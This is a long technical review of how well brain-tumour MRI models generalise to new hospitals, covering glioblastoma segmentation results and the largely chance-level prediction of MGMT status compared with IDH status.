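Pemberton and colleagues also conclude that nnU-Net's outlines of the tumour core were acceptable in about 97.5% of patients, because only 2.5% of the scores were outliers, meaning far from the model's usual range. But a model that scored equally badly on every patient would have no outliers, so the 97.5% figure doesn't show how many outlines were acceptable.

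In the external test, nnU-Net segmented whole glioblastomas more accurately than DeepMedic. Its median Dice was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for DeepMedic, and its median Hausdorff distance was 9 mm, compared with 45 mm. The larger distance suggests that DeepMedic often marked tissue far from the tumour.

### Federated training at 71 sites

Hospitals often can't share scans because of privacy law or disputes over ownership. Federated training lets them build a model together anyway. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model, the hospital trains it on its own scans, and only the updated weights (the numbers inside the network) go back. The server combines them and starts another round. The standard method, FedAvg, gives larger hospitals more influence:

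new weight = sum over hospitals of (hospital's patients / all patients) × hospital's weight.

If a hospital with 300 patients returns a value of 0.20 for some weight and one with 100 patients returns 0.40, the new value is 0.25.

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) studied 6,314 glioblastoma patients at 71 sites on six continents. They started with a model trained on 231 public cases and tested it at the hospitals before training it further. They then measured how much federated training improved its results in held-out patients from the participating hospitals and in patients from six sites that took no part in training.

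| Region | Starting model's mean Dice at the hospitals | Improvement, held-out patients | Improvement, six new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

If these are relative improvements, the final model scored about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87 on the held-out patients. The paper's abstract gives the whole-tumour improvement as 23%, which matches neither column.

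The starting model is the clearest exception to the rule that accuracy holds up on untreated adults. Its scores averaged only 0.66 over the three regions, even though the patients had all four sequences and the hospitals processed their scans in a standard way. The most likely reason is the small training set, though some of the hospitals' outlines were also wrong. At Site 48, faulty outlines kept the scores low and unstable throughout training.

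An intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases did much better than the starting model on patients from the new sites, but the final model, trained on more than twice as many cases, showed no significant further improvement. Pati and colleagues point out that the intermediate model already agreed with the reference outlines about as well as human experts agree with each other, which leaves little room for a better score.

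The researchers compared ten candidates for the final model on some of the patients from the new sites before choosing one, so the test at those sites was not fully independent. The candidates differed by less than 3%, so that choice can explain only a small part of the improvement.

### How federated evaluation works

Researchers can also send a finished model to hospitals just for testing. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used the procedure below, which Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*.

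1. The developer packs the model and all the software it needs into a container, a bundle that should run the same way on any computer.
2. The organisers run the container on a few training cases to check that it works and to measure its speed and memory use.
3. Each hospital puts its scans through the BraTS pipeline, and its own experts prepare the reference outlines.
4. The hospital runs a reference model, first on practice cases and then on its own patients, to find technical faults and problems with the data.
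5. A program called MedPerf runs the submitted models on the hospital's computers and scores them against the outlines.
6. The hospital returns the scores, sometimes with anonymous information about its data. The scans stay where they are.

Most of the work in this kind of testing is setup. Running 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, about 75 seconds per patient for each model. Getting the software to work at every hospital took several weeks of emails, error logs and video calls. Some hospitals did not allow Docker, the most common container system, so the organisers converted the containers to another format. Even so, five institutions could run only some of the models.

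The method also makes it hard to investigate why a model scores badly at one hospital, because the organisers usually can't look at the scans or find out which scanner made them. Participating hospitals should therefore keep their own record of each patient's scanner, treatment and tumour size, and break down the scores by these factors before sending them.

### Results from 32 institutions

The 2022 FeTS challenge is the largest external test of models trained on BraTS. Zenk and colleagues evaluated 41 models, all developed from the 1,251 BraTS 2021 training cases, on 2,625 patients at 32 institutions. Twenty-four institutions were new to the models. The other eight had contributed to the BraTS test set, and some of them had also supplied training scans, though from different patients. All scans were taken before surgery and included all four sequences.

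The top-ranked model's median Dice over the three regions was above 0.9 at most hospitals. Scores were lower at several others, most often for the tumour core and enhancing tumour, and some patients' tumours were outlined very poorly even at hospitals with high medians. The best models scored about the same at any given hospital, so switching between them would not have improved poor results there much. Scores varied much more between hospitals.

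Failures also occurred at hospitals that had supplied training scans, so an unfamiliar hospital can't be the only cause. When the organisers looked at failed cases that they were able to see, they found three common problems:

- The model marked bright patches from another disease as swelling.
- It missed small enhancing spots separate from the main tumour, or marked tissue as enhancing that was already bright before contrast.
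- It drew dead tissue in seemingly random places near the enhancing rim.

Some apparent failures were errors in the reference outlines. After the challenge, one organiser inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). In 43 cases, the annotators had labelled blood as enhancing tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, but nobody did the same check on outlines from the other 16 institutions.

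A tester can find many such errors by sorting patients by Dice score and starting with the lowest. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, the lowest-scoring 20% of cases, about 240 outlines, contained 68 of the 125 major errors (54.4%). About 28% of these outlines had major errors, compared with 6% of the rest. However, removing errors only from low-scoring cases would unfairly raise the model's average, so the tester should also inspect a random sample of the others and report the score with and without exclusions.

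The reference outlines may also have favoured models similar to those used to draft them. Hospitals new to the challenge started from the combined output of DeepMedic, DeepScan and nnU-Net and corrected it by hand, much as BraTS did. Seven of the ten top-ranked models used nnU-Net, but only two of the other 31 reported doing so. nnU-Net may simply be better, but comparing models against these outlines can't show how much of its lead comes from the outlines resembling its output.

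Despite that, the FeTS results are strong evidence that a model trained on about 1,250 varied cases can work well at most new hospitals. They apply mainly to glioblastoma, because the organisers describe their training and validation tumours as looking like glioblastoma and excluded tumours with no visible enhancement.

### Small lesions after treatment

Scans taken during treatment are a harder test because many patients have very little or no enhancing tumour left. Sørensen and colleagues tested HD-GLIO, a free nnU-Net model, on such scans at a Copenhagen hospital. HD-GLIO's developers trained it on 455 private scans from before or after surgery, not on BraTS, according to *Repurposing the Public BraTS Dataset for Postoperative Brain Tumour Treatment Response Monitoring*.

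The Copenhagen team took 66 consecutive follow-up scans from the summer of 2020 and excluded only six, all for missing sequences. This makes the patients unusually close to those a radiologist sees in routine work, although they all came from one hospital. HD-GLIO or the radiologists marked enhancing tumour in 31 of the 60 remaining patients.

| Volume of enhancing tumour | Patients | Median Dice | 95% interval |
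|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 cm³ | 13 | 0.86 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Less than 1 cm³ | 18 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.12 |
| All | 31 | 0.40 | 0.00–0.76 |

HD-GLIO's developers had reported median Dice scores of 0.89 to 0.91 for enhancing tumour. The Copenhagen result for larger tumours is close to that, so treatment alone did not make the model fail. Tumour size accounted for most of the difference, as it did for untreated patients in the earlier nnU-Net study of several hospitals, where mean Dice was 0.89 for tumours of at least 3 cm³ and 0.63 for smaller ones.

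Many of the zeros came from disagreements about whether there was any tumour. The radiologists marked enhancing tumour in 24 patients, and HD-GLIO found some in 19 of them. It also marked some in seven of the 36 patients in whom the radiologists had marked none. Among other things, it mistook scars, thickened membranes and a junction of blood vessels for tumour. The radiologists had also mistaken two vessels for tumour in one patient and, in another, overlooked a small tumour that HD-GLIO found.

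The overall median depends heavily on how the tester scores empty regions. In the other 29 patients, neither HD-GLIO nor the radiologists marked any enhancing tumour. Under the BraTS 2020 rule, each of these patients would have a Dice of 1, which would raise the median over all 60 patients from 0.40 to at least 0.86 without any change to the model or its outlines.

HD-GLIO looked much better when judged by volume than by overlap. Its volumes agreed with the radiologists' at 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one tumour of 103 cm³ made up 44% of all the enhancing volume, and a single large value can push this measure close to 1. In individual patients, HD-GLIO's volume was typically within about 2.8 cm³ above or below the radiologists'. That error is small for a large tumour, but it is more than the entire tumour in 18 of these patients. It could hide early regrowth, which follow-up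 scans are meant to detect.

### From untreated to treated patients

*On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization*, published in August 2026, tests how well models transfer between untreated patients in BraTS 2020 and treated patients in BraTS 2024. The researchers trained a separate network on each MRI sequence, only to separate tumour from everything else. The table gives mean Dice on the 2024 patients.

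| Sequence | Trained on 2024 patients | Trained on 2020 patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 0.783 | 0.582 | 0.201 |
| T2 | 0.742 | 0.623 | 0.119 |
| T1 | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.176 |
| T1c | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.164 |

Performance fell far less in the other direction. On the 2020 patients, the FLAIR network scored 0.773 when trained on 2020 data and 0.762 when trained on 2024 data. Models therefore seem to transfer better from treated to untreated patients than the other way round.

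Treatment may not be the whole reason, because the datasets differ in other ways. BraTS 2024 has about 1,350 cases and BraTS 2020 only 369, and a larger training set could improve a model regardless of treatment. The labels could also matter. The researchers merged all the tumour labels into one, but the paper doesn't state whether this included the surgical cavity. If it did, a network trained on untreated patients would score lower for leaving cavities unmarked, while a network trained on treated patients would lose nothing on brains without one, which would produce the same lopsided result.

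The paper concludes that FLAIR is the most robust sequence. This holds for networks trained on the 2024 data, but T2 did better than FLAIR when networks trained on the 2020 data were tested on scans from treated patients. The overall ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for a hospital choosing a sequence for follow-up scans.

Lesion size mattered here too. With FLAIR, the mean Dice was 0.49 for the quarter of image slices with the least tumour and 0.85 for the quarter with the most. Tumour areas in the lowest quarter averaged 171 pixels, about the size of a disc 15 mm across. The researchers tested only slices that contained tumour, so marking tumour in healthy slices would not have lowered a network's scores, and the scores are not comparable with those for whole scans.

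### Which patients the models outline badly

Even among untreated adults, some groups have consistently worse results. *Fairboard*, Ruffle and colleagues' April 2026 test of 18 BraTS models on UCSF-PDGM and UPENN-GBM patients, also estimated the effect of each patient characteristic on Dice while holding the others constant. The effects below are in standard deviations of the Dice score.

| Comparison | Region | Effect on Dice |
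|---|---|---|
| Other gliomas, compared with glioblastoma | Non-enhancing tumour | −1.37 |
| Other gliomas, compared with glioblastoma | Enhancing tumour | −1.05 |
| Grade 4, compared with grade 2 | Whole tumour | +0.87 |
| Grade 4, compared with grade 2 | Enhancing tumour | +1.27 |
| Biopsy only, compared with complete removal | All regions | −0.77 to −0.33 |
| Men, compared with women | Whole tumour | +0.13 |

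Diagnosis and grade had much larger effects than sex, and age had no clear effect. Lower-grade tumours often enhance little or not at all, which leaves the model with a smaller and fainter target. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers excluded 72 UCSF patients whose outlines contained swelling but no tumour core. These results are a good reason to apply the favourable FeTS findings only to glioblastoma, not to untreated adult glioma in general.

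The scans were taken before surgery, so the operation itself can't explain the link between surgery and segmentation accuracy. Surgeons often take only a biopsy when a tumour is deep or spread out, and such tumours may also be hard to outline. In a separate analysis, models outlined the whole tumour better when it was in the left half of the brain rather than the right, and when it was not at the back of the brain.

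Together, the recorded characteristics explained only 2% to 28% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest probably comes from things the datasets don't record, such as image quality or an irregular tumour shape. A hospital can't reliably predict from age, grade and diagnosis which outlines will be wrong, so someone still has to check each one.

This test used other public datasets, but the newer models had trained on some of the patients. Repeating the analysis without the BraTS patients would show whether the differences between groups are larger when none of the patients were in the models' training data.

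### Children

There is little evidence on children. Sørensen and colleagues cite a test of HD-GLIO on 42 young patients, in which the mean Dice was 0.67 for enhancing tumour and 0.41 for the surrounding abnormality. HD-GLIO's developers had reported medians of about 0.90 and 0.93 in adults. Means and medians are not directly comparable, but 0.41 is poor. HD-GLIO was trained only on adults, whose tumours often differ from children's in position and appearance. This one small test is enough to show that an adult model should be checked on children before it is used on them, but it doesn't establish how other models would perform.

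### Scans from sub-Saharan Africa

BraTS-Africa is a public collection from hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa, where scans tend to be of lower quality. *How We Won BraTS-SSA 2025* (2025) reports that it contains 146 cases: 95 adult gliomas and 51 other tumours. Testing a glioma-trained model on all 146 therefore introduces other tumour types as well as different scanners and a different population.

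*Bridging the Gap* (2023) is the most direct test of whether BraTS models work on these scans. Its researchers rebuilt the software that came second in BraTS 2022 and trained it in four ways:

- on 60 African cases
- on 1,251 BraTS cases
- on both sets together
- on the BraTS cases first, with further training on the African ones

The fourth version did best and came second in the African challenge. According to the summary in *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026), the model trained only on BraTS marked too little of the swelling in African scans, while the one trained only on African cases overfitted, learning details of its few training patients that did not apply to others. The same summary describes an unsuccessful attempt to sharpen the African scans with software before segmentation. It probably failed because sharpening can't restore information that the scanner never captured.

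*Generative Style Transfer for MRI Image Segmentation* (2025) found no such benefit from African data. Three models trained with or without African scans showed no significant difference in performance. The paper's headline score of 0.93 comes from cross-validation on African and BraTS cases combined, so it is an internal result and may be a poor guide to performance on the African patients. If they were as rare as in *Bridging the Gap* (60 of 1,311), a Dice score 0.30 lower for them than for everyone else would reduce the average by only 0.014.

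The 2025 challenge results seem to contradict the idea that African scans are difficult. Parida, Capellán-Martín and colleagues (2025) report these lesion-wise Dice scores on the hidden test sets in *Improving Pre-trained Adult Glioma Segmentation Models Using only Post-processing Techniques*:

| Test set | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| African patients | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.934 |
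| Other adult glioma patients | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.882 |

The comparison is unfair because the African patients were all untreated, while the other group included treated patients, whose small remaining tumours weigh heavily in lesion-wise scores. The two groups' scans were also segmented by different models, and the model used on the African scans had received extra training on African scans. The high scores still show that poor scan quality need not prevent good segmentation once a model has been trained on similar scans.

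The paper's main claim is that automatic corrections to the African tumour outlines improved a ranking score, which the team calculated itself, by 14.9%. On the 35 African validation patients, the corrections changed the Dice scores by no more than 0.001.

To measure how much accuracy a BraTS model loses on African scans, researchers would need to test one model, without extra training, on African and other patients using the same scoring method. All the patients would need to be untreated, with tumours of similar type and size. Until someone does this, a hospital with older scanners should expect to need some local training data, and enough other local patients to test whether the training worked.

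## Testing MGMT prediction on other patients

Models that predict MGMT status have done much worse on new patients than segmentation models have. Early studies reported accuracies of up to 95%, but on patients known to be new, most AUCs have been between 0.5 and 0.63.

### The 95% result and the challenge

The best-known high score comes from Yogananda, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *MRI-Based Deep-Learning Method for Determining Glioma MGMT Promoter Methylation Status*. They used T2 scans of 247 patients from public archives, 163 of whom had methylated tumours. Their network labelled each tumour voxel as methylated or unmethylated, and the more common label became the patient's result. In three-fold cross-validation, the network was right for 94.7% of patients and had an AUC of 0.93. They wrote that it was more accurate than laboratory tests, but their data could not show this because laboratory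 results were the reference.

The RSNA-MICCAI challenge produced a very different result later that year. The winning model, from Tunisia.ai (RSNA, *Brain Tumor AI Challenge (2021)*), had the highest AUC of 1,555 teams on the hidden test data, but it was only 0.62, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*.

In August 2022, Yogananda and colleagues told their journal that they had found errors involving their code and their training and test data, and the journal published an expression of concern. Nalawade, Yu and colleagues (2023), from the same group, corrected a related paper in *Errata*. They explain that a mistake in the cross-validation code made the program test the networks on patients used to train them. Fixing it lowered the MGMT network's accuracy on the archive data from 95% to 75%. Predicting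 methylation for all 247 patients in the original study would have been correct 66% of the time.

The 2021 paper had warned about data leakage in other groups' work and stated that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. A methods section can therefore describe a proper split that the code did not carry out.

### How a weak or useless model can score well

Training patients can also end up in the test set when a network reads scans slice by slice. If a developer shuffles all the slices before dividing them, slices of the same tumour end up in both sets. With 20 slices per patient and 80% of all slices used for training, almost every test slice comes from a patient in the training set, so the test largely measures memorization. Yogananda and colleagues raised this concern about two earlier studies with accuracies of 90% and 83%, but could not tell whether it had happened.

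Small samples are a second problem. The seven earlier studies that Kim and colleagues list had an average of 155 patients, and their accuracies ranged from 62% to 95%. *MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection* describes another study that reported 89% accuracy using 704 image measurements from only 53 patients. Even if none of those measurements were related to methylation, about 35 would show a statistically significant link to it at the usual 5% level. A developer who uses all the patients to pick the best measurements before cross-validating will get a score that is too high.

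Trying many models and reporting the best one has a similar effect. The table shows the average AUC of the highest-scoring model when every model guesses at random, assuming the models' scores are independent.

| Test patients in each class | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 models | Best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

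Models trained on the same patients tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it can still be large enough to matter. Oulia, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, tried 1,380 configurations of one network design on 582 BraTS patients, varying the sequences, the viewing plane and the number of slices. The best configuration had an AUC of 0.64 in validation, which on its own would have looked like a modest success, but 0.55 on the fifth of patients they had set aside.

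Even the challenge winner's AUC of 0.62 may be partly due to luck. If the hidden test set had 200 patients in each class, the highest AUC among 1,555 independent random guessers would average about 0.60.

### 420 models tested between BraTS and Seoul

Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough external test. They combined the 585 labelled BraTS patients with 400 patients from Seoul National University Hospital, all scanned before treatment. The share of methylated tumours was similar in the two groups (52% and 49%), and all scans went through the same processing.

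They trained four network designs on seven combinations of MRI sequences in three settings. They trained each version five times with different random starting values, for a total of 4 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 420 models. The table shows the best configuration in each setting.

| Training patients | Test patients | Mean AUC of five runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Seoul | 0.516 | 0.470–0.572 |
| Seoul | BraTS | 0.515 | 0.485–0.555 |
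| 80% of both groups | Another 10% of both groups | 0.517 | 0.459–0.645 |

The results in the last two rows are swapped between the paper's text and its results table. This version follows the text, because such a wide range is more likely in a test of about 98 patients than in one of 585. The 0.645 is also about what chance would produce, since the best of 140 models guessing at random would score 0.65 on average in a test that small.

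Of the 420 models, 252 (60%) had a test AUC that was not significantly different from 0.5. The other 40% did not necessarily perform better than chance, because an AUC can also be significantly below 0.5. Only 167 models scored above 0.5, fewer than the about 210 expected from guessing.

The models were also unstable. In the best BraTS-to-Seoul configuration, changing nothing but the random starting values moved sensitivity from 26% to 100%.

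Kim and colleagues then ran the top two challenge entries on the Seoul patients but could not run the third. The winner's AUC was 0.56 and the runner-up's was 0.51. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the winner's 95% confidence interval is 0.51 to 0.62. The winner therefore probably did a little better than guessing in Seoul, and the drop from its AUC of 0.62 in the challenge could be chance.

The paper concludes that conventional MRI cannot predict MGMT status, but acknowledges in its limitations that the experiments don't prove this. The networks had tens of millions of parameters and fewer than 1,000 training patients, so they could have missed a real but subtle pattern. The results do make a strong, easily learned pattern very unlikely. Kim and colleagues point out that other researchers have predicted IDH status from conventional scans with 87% to 92% accuracy, so neural networks can find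 genetic markers in such images when the visible differences are large enough.

### Why scores within BraTS level off near 0.62

In *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?*, Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues (2023) tested many more designs internally, on the RSNA-MICCAI patients. In five-fold cross-validation, the best average AUC was 0.62 with the Task 2 files and 0.63 with the Task 1 files of the same patients. The organisers had already standardised the Task 1 files, so a mistake in preparing the Task 2 scans is unlikely to explain the low scores. One of the networks also learned to classify lung nodules easily, so its design was not the problem.

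Saeed and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell methylated from unmethylated tumours. However, the standard networks trained on T1c or FLAIR had average AUCs between 0.55 and 0.63. If the networks were guessing, about half of these averages would be below 0.5, so something in the BraTS scans seems to be related to the labels.

The models may be recognising the hospital rather than methylation. The share of methylated tumours differs between the BraTS hospitals, so recognising the hospital could be enough to produce AUCs in this range. This would also explain why the models did worse in Seoul, where recognising a BraTS hospital doesn't help. Separate AUCs for each BraTS hospital would test this, but the public files don't identify the hospital for every patient.

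### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tried very different ways of getting more out of the scans:

- Chen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *mpMRI‐based MGMT methylation status prediction for glioblastoma through off‐the‐shelf deep features*, turned each scan into a video and processed it with networks trained to recognise human actions.
- Lizzi, Saponaro and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma*, compared radiomics, neural networks and a mixture of both. They also used diffusion scans, which show how water moves through tissue.
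- Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova (2025), in *The Multi-View Paradigm Shift in MRI Radiomics*, measured the dead tissue in the tumour core on T1c and FLAIR, then used a neural network to compress 288 measurements into 12.
- Zahirovic, Salomonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive MGMT-promotor methylation prediction in high grade gliomas using conventional MRI*, had two existing segmentation models outline the tumours and used only the volumes.

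| Study | Patients | Kind of test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 585 from BraTS | Internal, five-fold cross-validation | 0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues | 81 from UCSF-PDGM | New patients from a hospital that supplied BraTS scans | 0.62 |
| Oulia and colleagues | 582 from BraTS | Internal, on a held-out fifth | 0.55 |
| Lizzi and colleagues | 258 from UPENN-GBM | Internal, on 30 held-out patients | Mostly near 0.5 |
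| Lizzi and colleagues | 55 from UPENN-GBM with hand-corrected outlines | Internal, on a held-out 15% | 0.77 |
| Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova | 257 from UPENN-GBM | Internal | 0.77 |
| Zahirovic and colleagues | 70 from Lund, Sweden | None: the same patients throughout | 0.67–0.69 |

Only Chen and colleagues tested their model on patients from another collection. They found 328 UCSF-PDGM patients with an MGMT result and rightly removed 247 who were also in BraTS, which left only 81. They report an AUC of 0.62 with a standard error of 0.022, which is too small for a test on so few patients. If 62% of the 81 had methylated tumours, as in the whole collection, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC would be about 0.50 to 0.75.

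Their precision (positive predictive value) was 67%, compared with about 62% if every patient were called methylated. *Decoding MGMT Methylation* (2025) reports high precision for a method based on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild data, but that result may also partly reflect the share of patients who were methylated.

The two scores of 0.77 are the most encouraging. Lizzi and colleagues obtained theirs with hand-corrected outlines of the whole tumour, while automatic outlines of the same patients gave 0.47. They conclude that good outlines are crucial. But these AUCs come from 15% of 55 patients, which is only about eight people, perhaps three with methylated tumours and five without. That allows 15 pairings of a methylated with an unmethylated tumour, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by 0.07. The hand-corrected outlines did better in 12 of the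 20 combinations of sequence and tumour region, when about ten would be expected by chance.

Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova report a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.83 for their AUC of 0.77. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an interval this narrow requires about 257 test patients, which is the whole cohort. A held-out fifth would give roughly 0.64 to 0.90. Before comparing this score with others, readers should check which patients it covers and whether the compression network was also trained on them. Ordinary radiomics reached only 0.54 in the same study, or 0.64 after tuning. Lizzi and colleagues got mostly chance-level results from nearly the same number of patients in the same collection. Testing the model without retraining on another hospital's glioblastomas would show whether the compression step finds something that other methods miss.

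Zahirovic and colleagues found more swelling around methylated tumours (82 ml on average) than around unmethylated ones (61 ml). An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found the opposite. If both findings are right for their own patients, a rule for predicting methylation from swelling that was learned from one group would rank patients in the other group in reverse.

Their result may also partly reflect IDH status. Among the Lund patients with known IDH status, 6 of 30 with methylated tumours had an IDH mutation, compared with 1 of 35 with unmethylated tumours. Predicting methylation from IDH status alone would therefore give an AUC of 0.59 in these patients. Zahirovic and colleagues tried to adjust for IDH status, but so few patients had the mutation that the estimates were unstable.

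Other 2025 papers propose new model designs but give little evidence of how well they work at new hospitals. Alyahya and colleagues combined three views of each BraTS 2021 scan and reported that their model compares well with earlier ones. *Brain Foundation Models with Hypergraph Dynamic Adapter for Brain Disease Analysis* (2025) used five-fold cross-validation on the RSNA-MICCAI data, with 459 patients for training and 115 for validation in each fold.

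### Does MRI show MGMT status?

Researchers still disagree about whether the problem lies in the tumours, the labels or the models. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| MRI carries no usable signal | AUCs near 0.5 at every new hospital, whatever the model |
| MRI carries a weak signal | AUCs slightly but repeatedly above 0.5, even within one hospital and among tumours without an IDH mutation |
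| Inconsistent labels hide a stronger signal | Much higher AUCs when one laboratory tests every tumour and researchers leave out borderline results |
| The models need better outlines or other sequences | Higher AUCs on new patients after someone corrects the outlines or adds diffusion or blood-flow scans |

The evidence best fits a weak signal. The challenge winner did slightly better than guessing on patients from Seoul, and Astaraki and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.63 on UPENN-GBM. IDH status and differences between collections cannot easily explain the UPENN-GBM result, because few of those tumours have an IDH mutation and all the patients come from one hospital system. But the models that Kim and colleagues trained scored near chance, so it is still possible that there is no signal at all.

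A model with an AUC of 0.60 would be of little use to a doctor. If half the patients have methylated tumours, it would typically classify about 57 of every 100 patients correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

Poor labels probably lower the scores without being the main cause, because laboratory tests disagree too rarely to lower a good AUC this much. The Seoul labels also clearly contained information about the disease, since median time to progression among patients with glioblastoma was 514 days for methylated tumours and 328 days for unmethylated ones. In UPENN-GBM, where the labels come from a single type of test, Lizzi and colleagues still got mostly chance-level results.

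The idea that better inputs would solve the problem has even less support. The evidence on outlines comes from about eight test patients. Diffusion scans raised the AUC only slightly above chance, and the AUC fell when Lizzi and colleagues added radiomics. In Oulia and colleagues' study, combining the four standard sequences was no better than using the best one alone. Kim and colleagues recommend trying blood-flow scans as well as diffusion, but the recent studies described here did not test blood-flow scans.

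A more decisive study would use glioblastomas without an IDH mutation from several hospitals that contributed no data to BraTS, with about 130 patients per class at each hospital. The laboratories should report the percentage of methylation, not just whether each tumor is methylated. If MRI reflects methylation, the model's score should rise with that percentage within each hospital.

Researchers could test the label explanation on the same patients by scoring the fixed model on everyone, then again after excluding tumours near the cut-off and samples with too few tumour cells. *Variant allelic frequencies of driver mutations can identify gliomas* investigates a way to find such samples, using the share of DNA copies that carry a known tumour mutation to measure how much of the sample is tumour. Labels would be a major part of the problem if the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.75, but not if it hardly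 changed.

To test the other explanation, annotators who don't know the MGMT results should correct the outlines for all the patients, not just a few dozen. Developers could then train a version of the model on each set of outlines, train further versions with diffusion and blood-flow scans, and compare them all on the same new patients. They should also repeat the entire development process with the training labels shuffled. Any validation AUC above 0.5 from the shuffled version comes from luck and model selection, so the real model's AUC has to be higher than that.

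## Testing IDH prediction and comparing it with MGMT

Models predict IDH status in new patients much better than MGMT status, with external AUCs for IDH mostly between 0.75 and 0.94. However, IDH-mutant tumours tend to be lower-grade and occur in younger people, so a model can score well by recognising grade or age instead of the mutation. Few studies have checked for this.

### Two studies that tested both markers

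Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues used similar pipelines to predict IDH and MGMT status in *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* (August 2026). They trained neural networks on T1c and FLAIR scans from UCSF-PDGM and UPENN-GBM, then tested them unchanged on MU-Glioma-Post.

| Measure | IDH, internal | IDH, external | MGMT, internal | MGMT, external |
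|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients | 30 | 558 | 29 | 482 |
| Patients labelled positive | 15 | 96 | 15 | 187 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 95% interval for the AUC | 0.84–1.00 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.47–0.88 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Average precision | 0.944 | 0.418 | 0.655 | 0.450 |
| Brier score | 0.174 | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.403 |

IDH prediction clearly did better than MGMT prediction on the external patients, since the two intervals don't overlap. Its AUC also fell further, by 0.17 compared with 0.11 for MGMT, but it had started higher.

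Average precision for IDH fell from 0.944 internally to 0.418 externally. To calculate it, a tester ranks patients from highest to lowest score, finds the share of positives among the patients down to each positive patient, and averages these shares. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of positive patients in the test set, which was 50% internally and 17% externally. If scores follow a normal curve in each class, a model with an AUC of 0.94 would have an average precision of about 0.81 when 17% of patients are positive. The change in patient mix therefore explains only about a quarter of the fall, and worse ranking explains the rest.

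The MGMT model's Brier score was above 0.25 on every dataset, including the internal one, so its probabilities were less accurate than giving every patient a 50% chance of methylation.

At the threshold the researchers had fixed beforehand, the IDH model classified 385 of the 558 external patients as mutant, but only 86 of those 385 were. It correctly identified 90% of the mutant tumours but only 35% of the non-mutant ones, compared with 87% of the non-mutant ones in the internal test. The paper compares the 90% favourably with results from other studies, but high sensitivity is easy to achieve when a model classifies more than two thirds of all patients as mutant.

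All the external scans were taken after treatment, and all the training scans before it. The hospital, scanners and patients also differed, so the test can't show which difference lowered the model's performance. Testing the same model on untreated patients from another hospital, such as those in the Erasmus collection, would remove treatment as a possible cause.

Christodoulou and colleagues argue that 0.77 is a lower bound on performance before surgery, because treatment obscures the tumour but doesn't change its IDH status. This is plausible but unproven, because scans taken after treatment could also contain clues to IDH status that earlier scans lack. For example, people with IDH-mutant tumours live longer, so their scans may have been taken longer after surgery.

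The internal AUC of 0.94 is an unreliable baseline for measuring the drop, because it comes from 30 patients and the 96 unclassified UPENN-GBM tumours appear to have been labelled as mutant.

The second study, by Astaraki and colleagues, used radiomics and measurements of tumour location in the brain. The table gives the AUCs of their models trained on UCSF-PDGM. No known patient overlap affects these tests.

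| Marker | Cross-validation in UCSF-PDGM | Tested on UPENN-GBM | Tested on LUMIERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH | 0.972 | 0.764 | 0.726 |
| MGMT | 0.685 | 0.628 | 0.624 |

The external IDH scores don't measure mutation prediction cleanly, because the researchers compared tumours labelled "wildtype" (without the mutation) with all the rest. In UPENN-GBM, the rest include the same 96 unclassified tumours. In LUMIERE, the rest are one mutant tumour and ten listed as "negative", which probably means a test found no mutation.

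Even a perfect mutation detector would probably score only about 0.58 against the UPENN-GBM labels, so the score of 0.764 probably also reflects some other difference between the unclassified patients and the rest, such as older scanners.

Astaraki and colleagues also report much smaller drops, of 3.2 percentage points for IDH and 4.3 for MGMT. These figures match a different comparison, between the UCSF model's score on LUMIERE and the score of a model trained on LUMIERE itself. This comparison estimates how much performance a hospital loses by using someone else's model instead of its own. By this measure, the MGMT model lost nothing on UPENN-GBM, where a locally trained model scored 0.622.

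### Foundation models on five cohorts

In June 2026, Hollet and colleagues tested whether large pretrained networks predict IDH status more reliably. They compared four image models with two radiomics-based methods: logistic regression and TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial data tables. All six used only T1c and FLAIR. They kept the image models frozen and trained a linear classifier on their outputs.

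They split each of four untreated cohorts (UCSF-PDGM, UPENN-GBM, Erasmus and UTSW) at random five times, with 70% of patients for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They then ran each trained model on every patient in the other cohorts, including UCSD-PTGBM, where most patients had been treated.

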